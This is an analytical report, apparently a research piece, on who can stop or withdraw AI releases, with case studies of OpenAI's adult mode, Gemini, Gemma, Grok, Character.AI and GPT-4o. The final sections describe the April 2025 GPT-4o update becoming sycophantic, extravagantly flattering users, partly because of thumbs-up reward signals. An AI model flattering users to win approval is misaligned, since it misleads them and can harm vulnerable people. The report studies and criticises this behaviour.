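5. The stated reason, in the company's own words and with a date, since it may change later.
6. Other plausible reasons, meaning anything else that could have led to the same decision.
7. The number of days from the first warning to the decision. If work continued for months after a warning, the warning alone wasn't enough.
8. What had to change before release. If the condition is a test that a particular team must certify, that team has some power over the launch. A promise of "more research" doesn't point to anyone.

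A withdrawn or delayed release counts as vetoed only if someone still wanted to ship it. If the product team itself delays a launch because it concludes that a feature doesn't work, the delay is not a veto.

### Grading the evidence

- Grade A: sworn testimony, or an internal document from the time.
- Grade B: an on-the-record statement by a named participant or by the company.
- Grade C: a journalist's report based on unnamed people.
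- Grade D: inference from timing, job titles or written rules.

Each fact gets its own grade. Zico Kolter's testimony is grade A evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice formally requested a delay, but it doesn't identify the models. A company's statement is grade B evidence of what the company did, but weaker evidence of why, because the company chose the wording.

A conclusion about who holds the veto gets the same grade as the weakest fact it depends on. Suppose a leaked email proves that a lawyer objected to a launch on Monday, and the company cancels it on Tuesday. The objection is grade A, but the claim that the lawyer stopped the launch is grade D until there is evidence that the objection led to the cancellation.

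The decider is classified as undetermined if the only evidence is grade D, if two explanations fit about equally well but point to different people, or if dropping a single unconfirmed report would change the answer.

Even when a case is undetermined, we can rule someone out as the veto holder by establishing that they asked the company to stop and that it carried on.

### How a case can mislead

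The most serious error comes from missing objections that succeed before a feature is announced. Suppose that safety staff at a company object to ten features in a year. The company drops eight during planning and announces the other two, then cancels one and ships the other. Investors object to two features, both already announced, and the company cancels both. Someone counting news stories would find that investors succeeded two times out of two and safety staff one out of two, when safety staff actually succeeded nine times out of ten.

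This error is likely whenever every known case is a launch that the company had already announced or somebody had leaked. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only after a newspaper reported it. Executives occasionally mention something they chose not to build. In August 2025, for example, Sam Altman said that OpenAI hadn't added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025), but his remark doesn't show whether anyone had proposed one. Correcting the error properly requires a complete log of reviews that includes abandoned projects. Testimony about how often a body has caused delays, like Kolter's, is a partial substitute.

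Companies also choose flattering reasons. It's a warning sign if the reason changes from one statement to the next, or if it was just as true months earlier, when the company still planned to launch. An internal message from before the announcement would be the best check, and a threshold published in advance also helps. OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had written down that level long before, so it couldn't have invented the standard to justify the delay.

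A company that withdraws or delays a release because it lacks computing power or has changed strategy can appear to be acting out of caution. It will probably also cut other products in the same weeks, including some that don't share the supposed danger, and move their staff and computers elsewhere. Budgets and capacity plans would show the real reason, and so would a later launch with the same safeguards once the company had capacity to spare.

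The person who announces a decision may have had no part in it, and a spokesperson almost never makes the decision. An announcement that "we" decided is too vague to show who did. Minutes, approval records or testimony would identify the person responsible.

A smaller, easy mistake is to count ten articles about one newspaper's investigation as ten pieces of evidence rather than one. Identical quotations usually reveal the shared source, and tracing each claim to whoever first reported it prevents the mistake.

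### Adult mode, from announcement to hold

In October 2025 Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) reports, citing multiple people, that the comment wasn't planned and surprised the company's PR team. It also surprised many other employees and executives, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed by Futurism. When critics such as the businessman Mark Cuban attacked the plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

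OpenAI first scheduled adult mode for December, then for the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the launch again. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode' even further*, a spokesperson told the journalist Alex Heath that the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users", including improvements to intelligence and personality. OpenAI still intended to release the feature at that time.

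Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this and told the newspaper that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments before making any product decision. When AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add" (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

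Most of what follows comes from other outlets' accounts of reporting by the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, both of which relied heavily on unnamed sources.

### Who objected

Hours before Altman's post, OpenAI had introduced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing and AI. The council unanimously opposed adult mode when the company briefed it in January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported. Its members expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get around the age checks. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the company had already told the council it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

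Employees worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and chats that replace real relationships. Some asked how the feature served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Business Today (2026) reports that a former senior employee told the Financial Times they had left partly because of the issue.

The best-known internal critic, Ryan Beiermeister, led product policy, the group that wrote the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI dismissed her early in 2026, soon after she raised concerns about adult mode. TechRadar reported that OpenAI attributes the dismissal to an allegation of discrimination, unrelated to her objections, and that she calls the allegation "absolutely false". The dispute matters for how risky it is to object at OpenAI, but it hardly affects the question of a veto, because on either account the project continued after she raised concerns.

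Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. The Next Web infers in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) that this "may have been the decisive objection". Investors had a recent example to worry about in Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), Grok had generated sexual images of children, and users could still make non-consensual sexualised images after a safety patch.

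Separately, the engineers found it hard to train models to produce sexual content reliably after training earlier ones to avoid it. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. These problems may have been enough to delay the launch even if everyone at OpenAI had supported it.

### How many minors would have got in

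OpenAI planned to rely on software that guesses a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that at one point the software mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, so that error rate would give about 12 million of them access to adult mode. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof (Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*).

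Reports based on the Financial Times give a different measure, an error rate of about 10%, apparently for all users. It would include adults whom the software mistakes for children, though these adults are only locked out. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March, so a 10% rate would mean 90 million wrong guesses. If 12 million of those were minors who passed as adults, the other 78 million were adults who couldn't get in. The two rates may come from different tests, so this calculation only illustrates how they could be consistent.

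A stricter cut-off would keep out more minors and more adults. Even if only 1% of minors got through, that would be a million a week, so somebody at OpenAI had to choose an acceptable rate. No published account gives that rate or identifies who would have set it.

OpenAI started using the same kind of software on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20 to help decide which accounts probably belonged to under-18s, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). So OpenAI considered the software good enough for that job, but may reasonably have wanted better accuracy before relying on it to keep minors away from erotica.

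### Lawsuits and the shift to business products

By late March OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. That same week it listed the lawsuits among the top risks to its business in a document for investors. In one of the suits, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, alleges that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. The US Federal Trade Commission was also examining how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies might harm children and teenagers.

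None of the lawsuits could have been about adult mode, which never launched, but they made its dangers easier to imagine. They don't explain the timing well, because Panzer counted seven psychological-harm lawsuits against OpenAI in 2025, and the company was still telling its advisers the following January that it would go ahead. The lawsuits gave OpenAI a good legal reason to stop, but that isn't evidence that the legal department stopped the release, and the published accounts don't mention a lawyer who objected.

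A change of strategy fits the timing better. Within days, OpenAI also shut down its video app, Sora, and scaled back Instant Checkout, a shopping feature inside ChatGPT. It was focusing on business customers and seemed to be preparing to go public, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). Investors preferred a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants. TechSpot described the hold as part of a turn away from what OpenAI called "side quests".

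But adult mode wasn't an obvious distraction. Altman had suggested that erotica would boost growth and revenue, and he announced the feature amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. It would have launched with text only, so it probably needed far less computing power than Sora's videos. If OpenAI dropped it for commercial reasons, somebody must have decided that the extra revenue wasn't worth the trouble, which was partly legal and reputational.

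Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, called the hold "a pure business decision" in an interview with Axios. He added that this was no time for a company to spook investors with legal, regulatory or political uncertainty. His business explanation therefore includes legal and regulatory concerns.

### The classification

| Field | Adult mode, March 2026 | Grade |
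| --- | --- | --- |
| What and when | Hold on text-only erotica for verified adults, before general release | B |
| First objection | Public critics in October 2025; the advisory council in January 2026 | B for the critics, C for the council |
| Decider | Not reported | Undetermined |
| Announcer | OpenAI, in a statement to the Financial Times | B |
| Stated reason | Long-term research; earlier in March, higher priorities | B that OpenAI gave these reasons |
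| Other plausible reasons | Unsafe output, age checks, investors' worries, lawsuits, business strategy | C for the first three, D for the others |
| Days from warning to decision | 54 to 84, counting from the council's briefing in January to March 26 | C |
| What had to change | Research first; no published test, deadline or approver | B |

Altman probably agreed to the hold, since he had personally promised the feature and it's hard to see who could have shelved it without his consent. This inference is grade D evidence. He may have made the decision himself or accepted a recommendation from Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business at the time. The *Preparedness Framework* can't settle which, because it doesn't cover erotica.

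The case does rule out a veto for the advisory council, at grade C, because work continued for weeks after its members objected unanimously. The communications staff couldn't stop Altman's announcement because they didn't know it was coming, though they may have had more influence over the hold. Perhaps nobody used a veto. If the product team had decided by March that it couldn't make the feature safe, nobody needed to overrule it.

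### If one report is wrong

If the Wall Street Journal was wrong and the council's members had only asked for better age checks, OpenAI could have been following their advice when it delayed the launch. We would lose the evidence that the council lacked a veto, but we still wouldn't know who made the decision.

If the Financial Times was wrong about the investors, the case for outside pressure would be much weaker. The technical trouble and the change of strategy would remain, and both point towards OpenAI's own product leaders. An error about the technical trouble would matter more, because if the models were ready to ship, the launch didn't simply slip, and it is much more likely that somebody stopped a feature others still wanted.

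Semafor's report affects only what we can conclude about the communications staff. If Altman cleared his post with them, they had a chance to object, and either didn't or were overruled. The classification doesn't rely on OpenAI's promise of research, so it would hold even if that promise were entirely insincere.

Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that adult mode still had no launch date in early September 2026. If OpenAI publishes the research and reports a much lower error rate for minors before launching, its stated reason for the delay will look more credible. If it launches the feature with the same age checks during a slump in usage, the delay was probably about business priorities.

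## Releases withdrawn over legal claims and public criticism

OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode before launch, but companies have also withdrawn features that people were already using, after a legal claim or public anger. In the six cases below, the quickest withdrawals took hours or days and mostly followed bad press or a politician's complaint. Character.AI, by contrast, kept open-ended chat available to minors for about a year after families began to sue. It isn't clear who made the decision in any of the six cases, and safety frameworks don't help answer that because they cover only catastrophic risk.

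### Galactica

Meta's Galactica was a language model for science, trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta put a demo online in November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and advertised that it could summarise research and write wiki articles. It also produced plausible falsehoods, some of them highly offensive. After an outcry, Meta took the demo down on November 17, three days after launching it, according to VentureBeat (2023).

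Papers with Code, the Meta team behind the model, tweeted that it had "paused the demo for now", Vice reported. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, added: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He evidently would have preferred to keep it online, which makes a veto plausible, but this doesn't show who insisted on the pause.

A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had wanted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". Ross Taylor, who led the research, hinted at other reasons in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. He told Lambert that he wasn't sure he could discuss why the demo came down, and that "the true reasons" would astonish people. His remark is grade B evidence that the official explanation is incomplete, but it doesn't show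 whether the lawyers, the press office or someone else was responsible.

Nobody seems to have tried to stop the launch of Galactica. A team member wrote, in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced, that the eight people behind it were overstretched and had released the demo "without checks".

Galactica stayed available to researchers. When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get access. LeCun said this was because of the outcry over Galactica. The release stayed limited until somebody leaked Llama's weights a week later.

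### Google's pause on images of people

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse Nazis when they asked for pictures of the Second World War. On February 22, Android Authority's *Google pauses AI image generation of people after Gemini creates questionable content* (2024) described a backlash that had been growing for 24 hours. By then Google had stopped Gemini from generating images of people, a feature it had launched about three weeks earlier.

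A spokesman announced the pause. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures, and to show a range of people. The tuning hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense, and the model had also become too cautious, refusing harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that "we" had decided to pause the feature, without saying who made the decision.

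There's no sign that a legal claim led Google to pause Gemini's pictures of people. The pressure was political, and Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* noted that House Republicans had joined the criticism and that the subject would probably come up at a hearing in Congress. Communications and policy staff therefore had an obvious reason to want the feature withdrawn, and so did product staff, because users weren't getting the pictures they asked for. It's unclear which function made the decision.

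Google brought back images of people in August 2024, six months later, at first for paying users working in English. Dave Citron, a senior director of product, announced the change. Google had also moved to a newer image model. According to NBC Los Angeles, the new limits ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, and excessive gore, violence or sex. The long gap suggests that Google was trying to fix the feature, because it could have switched the old version back on within weeks if it had only wanted to wait for the criticism to fade.

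The episode may also have changed who could stop later launches. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff "structural changes" and "improved launch processes" in a note that Michigan Public (2024) quoted. Lambert thinks the backlash helped push Google to reorganise its Gemini work.

### The Sky voice

Of the six cases, OpenAI's removal of a ChatGPT voice called Sky is the clearest example of lawyers' letters leading a company to withdraw a release. Sky was one of five voices OpenAI launched on September 25, 2023. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to provide a sixth, and she had declined. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), he asked again on May 10, 2024, three days before the company introduced GPT-4o.

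Many people thought Sky, the voice in the GPT-4o demo, sounded like Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Altman had tweeted the word "her". OpenAI had been discussing the matter with Johansson's team since May 15 when it paused Sky on May 19, almost eight months after the voice first appeared.

Scarlett Johansson's lawyers had sent OpenAI two letters asking exactly how it had created the Sky voice, but they hadn't filed a lawsuit. Johansson said that OpenAI then "reluctantly agreed" to take Sky down, according to *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (Gerut, 2024). OpenAI said it acted "out of respect for her concerns".

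Johansson published her statement on May 20, hours after OpenAI announced the pause. The letters therefore had their effect before most of the public knew she had complained, which favours a legal explanation. But users had been commenting on the resemblance for days, and communications staff could foresee the headlines if a film star accused the company of copying her voice, so the letters were a warning of bad publicity as well as a legal threat.

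OpenAI insisted that another actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice, and that it had cast her before approaching Johansson. If so, it may have had a decent legal defence but gave up the voice anyway. With four other voices available, it had little to gain by fighting. Altman probably agreed to the removal, since he had courted Johansson personally and the letters went to both him and the company, but this is only grade D evidence. OpenAI planned to add more voices but didn't promise in its post to bring Sky back.

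Two days before OpenAI withdrew the Sky voice, Jan Leike, its departing head of alignment, wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". Johansson's complaint concerned one voice out of five, while Leike wanted OpenAI to change what it worked on, which would have required it to give up far more. The different outcomes are therefore weak evidence that a lawyer's letter outweighs a senior safety researcher.

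### Gemma and the senator

Gemma is a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. Until the end of October 2025, Google also offered it in AI Studio, a website where developers can try models. Two people complained that Gemma had generated false claims that they had committed crimes, and Google responded to the two complaints very differently.

The first was Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He says he sent Google several cease-and-desist letters over roughly two years about false statements by its AI products, according to Particle.news' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google, Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*. The rest happened within ten days:

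- October 22: Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over Gemma and two other products, Bard and Gemini.
- October 29: Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee raised his case at a Senate hearing. Markham Erickson, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy, replied that such "hallucinations" were a known problem and that Google was working to reduce them.
- October 30: Blackburn (2025) wrote to Pichai that Gemma had also falsely described a sexual misconduct allegation against her, with links to articles that didn't exist. She told Google to shut the model down "until you can control it".
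- October 31: She published the letter. Hours later, Google announced that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio.

Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, observed that Google was vague about why it removed the models. The timing strongly suggests that the senator's complaint prompted the removal. Starbuck's lawsuit already covered Gemma, and Google had left the model in place for nine days after he filed it.

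Nine days is a short time for a large company to react to a lawsuit, and Google's lawyers may already have been recommending a removal when the letter arrived. The letter called Gemma's answer "an act of defamation", so it raised a legal problem as well as a political one. The policy staff had the most direct warning, because Erickson had faced Blackburn in public two days earlier. There's no evidence of what they advised or who made the decision.

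The withdrawal was also partial. On November 19 Blackburn (2025) wrote again, complaining that developers could still use Gemma, which people had downloaded more than 200 million times. Google had acknowledged in its reply to her that developers still had access, and had distinguished between consumer products and models for developers. It could remove Gemma from its own website but couldn't recall the downloaded copies. Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini didn't invent any crimes when asked the same question about her, and argued that Google therefore already knew how to prevent the problem. Her challenge is fair, but Gemini is Google's flagship model, and it may not be possible to reproduce all of its accuracy in Gemma.

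Google was offering a new version, Gemma 4, in AI Studio by April 2, 2026, five months after the removal, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Character.AI's ban for minors

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots with invented or borrowed personalities. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit their daily chat time until then.

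Before Character.AI moved to ban children from talking to its chatbots, it faced growing pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits" alleging that the chatbots had harmed children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that families had been filing those suits over the previous year.

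The company kept the feature for about a year after the legal warnings began, and then gave users another 27 days. The early lawsuits clearly weren't enough to make it act sooner. Perhaps the later ones raised the likely cost too far, or legislation began to look probable, or the company's managers changed their minds about the danger. Any of these could have led to the same announcement, but each would suggest that different people were behind the decision.

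The notice period is ambiguous as well. A company that believed its product was hurting children could have ended their access overnight, as OpenAI did with Sky. But some teenagers were probably attached to their chatbots, and a sudden cut-off might have upset them badly.

Character.AI still serves teenagers but replaced the feature with something narrower. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes a separate service for teens with restricted chat and a two-hour daily limit. How much this protects them depends on whether the company can identify users under 18, which critics doubted when it announced the ban.

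### Grok's two restrictions

xAI's chatbot Grok operates inside the social network X, where it can edit pictures that users post. Around the start of 2026, users were asking it to undress photographs of women and children. Researchers found that it was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, Nolan (2026) reported.

xAI first acted on January 9, after several weeks of outcry. Automated replies from Grok's account told users that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". The limit had large gaps even for people who didn't pay. It stopped them only when they replied publicly to Grok, and they could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in the app, according to TechSpot (2026). The separate Grok app hadn't changed either.

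Five days later, on January 14, X's safety team announced a stricter limit, under which Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. By then California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and several countries had blocked Grok or begun their own inquiries, LexisNexis reported.

The same announcement contains the best evidence of legal influence in any of these cases. X also promised to stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by DW. A company would have little reason to make that rule depend on the user's country if it was worried mainly about the victims or the headlines rather than about breaking the law. The ban on editing applied everywhere, so it could have been a response to the regulators, the press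 or both.

xAI introduced its first, incomplete restriction after weeks of criticism in the press, and its second after regulators had also complained. This timing suggests that the regulators influenced the second restriction, but xAI also had other reasons to try again, since the bad publicity was continuing and the first restriction had obviously failed.

On January 14, Elon Musk asked users whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation, so he evidently knew about the changes, but it isn't public whether he ordered them.

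It also isn't clear how much xAI withdrew. On January 15, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the editing still worked. When X later let users block Grok from editing their uploaded photos, Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* said the January limits had achieved "only partial success at best".

### Speed and the kind of harm

| Withdrawal | Which pressure came first | Time to withdrawal | Harm | What came back |
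| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galactica demo | Public criticism | At most three days | False and offensive text | No demo; Llama, for approved researchers |
| Gemini images of people | Public criticism | About a day | Inaccurate and offensive pictures | A revised feature after six months |
| Sky voice | Users' comments, then lawyers' letters | Four days from the start of talks | Alleged copying of a voice | No promise to restore it |
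| Gemma in AI Studio | Lawyers' letters and a lawsuit, then a senator | Nine days from the lawsuit, hours from the published letter | False accusations of crimes | Gemma 4 after five months |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors | Lawsuits | About a year, plus 27 days' notice | Alleged harm to children | A restricted service for teens |
| Grok's image editing | Public criticism, then regulators | Weeks to the first limit, five more days to the second | Sexualised images of real people, including children | Most of the feature never left |

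The severity of the harm doesn't predict how quickly a company responds. Google took about a day to stop producing embarrassing pictures of Nazis, while xAI took weeks to put even a weak limit on sexual images of real women and children.

How much the company would lose by withdrawing a release is a better predictor. Sky was one of five voices, Galactica was a research demo, and developers who lost Gemma in AI Studio could still download it. By contrast, open-ended chat was most of what Character.AI offered, and xAI's first restriction kept image editing available to paying customers. Gemini's images fit this explanation less well, because Google gave up a new feature of its main chatbot for six months.

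A company's existing reputation may matter too. Taylor told Lambert that people still associated Meta with the 2016 election when Galactica came out, and that the first successful chatbot was always going to come from a company with "less reputational baggage". Google had a similar problem with conservatives, who already suspected it of bias. A start-up like Character.AI had a shorter record to defend. Six cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially since they exclude products that stayed on the market unchanged after a scandal.

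### Do lawyers have the strongest veto?

Google's handling of Starbuck's suit suggests that a serious lawsuit doesn't usually stop a product, as it would if lawyers held the veto. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who saw or believed the false statements and hadn't shown the "actual malice" that a public figure must prove. It was offering Gemma in AI Studio again before the judge ruled. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied the motion on July 24 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026), which leaves Google exposed to liability for what Bard wrote (Claims Journal, 2026).

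OpenAI likewise kept ChatGPT running despite the lawsuits over users' deaths. Character.AI's year of lawsuits before its ban fits the same pattern.

These cases show that being sued isn't enough to stop a release, but not that anybody overruled the company's lawyers, who may have advised it to keep the product and fight. Better evidence would be an internal record of a general counsel telling the company to withdraw something and the chief executive refusing.

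A company also has more choices in a lawsuit than in a scandal, because it can argue for years or pay to end the case. Starbuck had sued Meta over similar false statements in April 2025. They settled that August, and he went on to advise Meta about bias in its AI. A company can't settle with everyone who is angry on social media, and withdrawing the feature is often the quickest way to calm them. This probably gives communications staff more influence than lawyers in the first few days, unless, as with Sky, the lawyers can point to one person whose complaint is easy to satisfy.

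Lawyers may have more power before a product exists, when it is easier to refuse and outsiders never hear about it. Before Galactica, Taylor and his colleagues at Papers with Code wanted to compete with Hugging Face by hosting AI models for other people to use. He told Lambert that Meta's leadership didn't support the idea because hosting might expose the company to legal risk. This is grade B evidence that fear of liability stopped a product, although Taylor attributed the refusal to the leadership and didn't mention a lawyer. Meta had nothing to withdraw, and the episode became public only because Taylor mentioned it in an interview.

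## Releases shaped by product teams

Product staff at OpenAI have no written veto, but they can shape a release by setting its date, choosing how to measure its success and influencing which objections count as a reason to stop. The best-documented example is GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025. OpenAI squeezed some of its safety tests into one week to launch the model on time. A year later, it released an update that users had preferred in trials, even though some expert testers thought something was off. It withdrew the update within days.

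### Dates, measures and objections

Once a launch has a date, anyone who wants more time has to justify the delay. A short schedule also limits what testers can find. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over a user's death, cites a Financial Times interview with someone involved in testing GPT-4, who said that some dangerous abilities turned up only two months into testing.

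The measure of success affects which version of a model looks best. Nick Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to develop products and now runs ChatGPT, wanted to know how often people used the chatbot hourly, daily, weekly and monthly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, he recalled that this was controversial in early 2023, when colleagues cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

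OpenAI argues that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That's often true, but visit counts don't show whether a user is satisfied or dependent. When researchers from OpenAI and MIT had 981 people use the chatbot daily for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it is a reason not to treat more use as success.

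An objection also carries less weight if the company hasn't classed the problem as one that can block a launch. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked catastrophic risks in April 2025. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher told the magazine that it was reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, partly because it's hard to test before release. The point about testing is fair, but terms of service restrict how customers use a model and don't cover how the model treats them. The change left fewer grounds for delaying a launch, though nothing public shows that product staff asked for it.

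### The week before GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on the GPT-4o launch in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people said that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risk. The launch was the first big chance to apply the new *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the catastrophic risk tests began. Testers finished them in a single week despite complaints, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

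The party proves little, since companies book events in advance and the staff expected the model to pass. The "fallback plan" described by a member of the preparedness team, who mostly defended the process, is more revealing. In April, he and OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

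Under this plan, the tests could change which version launched but weren't expected to move the launch date. The plan was a sensible precaution, and it also spared the company from choosing between the date and the test results.

The team held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. The team member said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

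OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and promised more time in future.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* partly supports her. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, tested versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, from about two months before the May 13 launch to about six weeks after it. The single week refers only to the tests for catastrophic risk.

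Held's promise of more time looks weaker in hindsight. The Carrier complaint cites an April 2025 Financial Times article headlined "OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time".

### What later lawsuits allege

The *First Amended Complaint* filed by Adam Raine's family alleges that Sam Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward from later in the year to May 13 after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14, and that he "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time. The Carrier complaint makes the same allegations. If the allegations are true, this would be one of the clearest known overrides of safety staff at any AI company, though by the chief executive rather than the product team.

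Neither complaint gives a source for the claim that Altman personally overruled anyone. The Carrier complaint is also careless in places. It treats a tester's remark that shorter testing was "reckless" as being about GPT-4o, but the remark comes from an article published eleven months after the launch and mainly about newer models. It also repeats the claim that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the Deployment Safety Board, although Murati testified that it hadn't. Until documents or depositions support the allegation about Altman, it rests mostly on timing, which is grade D evidence.

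The lawsuits also connect the rushed week of testing to harms that the tests weren't designed to find. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that has brought many of these suits, claims in a press release that OpenAI ignored internal warnings that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. The complaints reported in 2024 were about tests for dangers such as weapons and hacking, and another month of those tests wouldn't have shown how the model talks to a suicidal teenager.

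OpenAI responded in court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The Raine complaint gives a reason to doubt how much that proves, citing figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when the test was a longer conversation. The longer test may have been harder in other ways too, but people confide in ChatGPT over long conversations, so a model could pass the single-prompt test and fail many of the people who most need it to work.

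### The April 2025 update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with its next contested GPT-4o release. In the first, a short one titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, it admitted that some testers had had doubts before the launch.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and users' feedback. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

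Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58 if the main signal counts for 80% of the total, but the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.60 if the two signals count equally.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. They then gave a small share of users those versions in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

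HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off. It tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal test result.

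OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few experts' unease, and it launched HH because the users who tried it had liked it. The company wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," but didn't say who made it. Turley is a plausible candidate because he was overseeing the update, but that is only an inference from his job.

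The withdrawal was quick:

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI started the rollout, and completed it the next day.
- Sunday, April 27: After two days of complaints and monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
- Monday, April 28: It began restoring the previous version, three days after completing the release.
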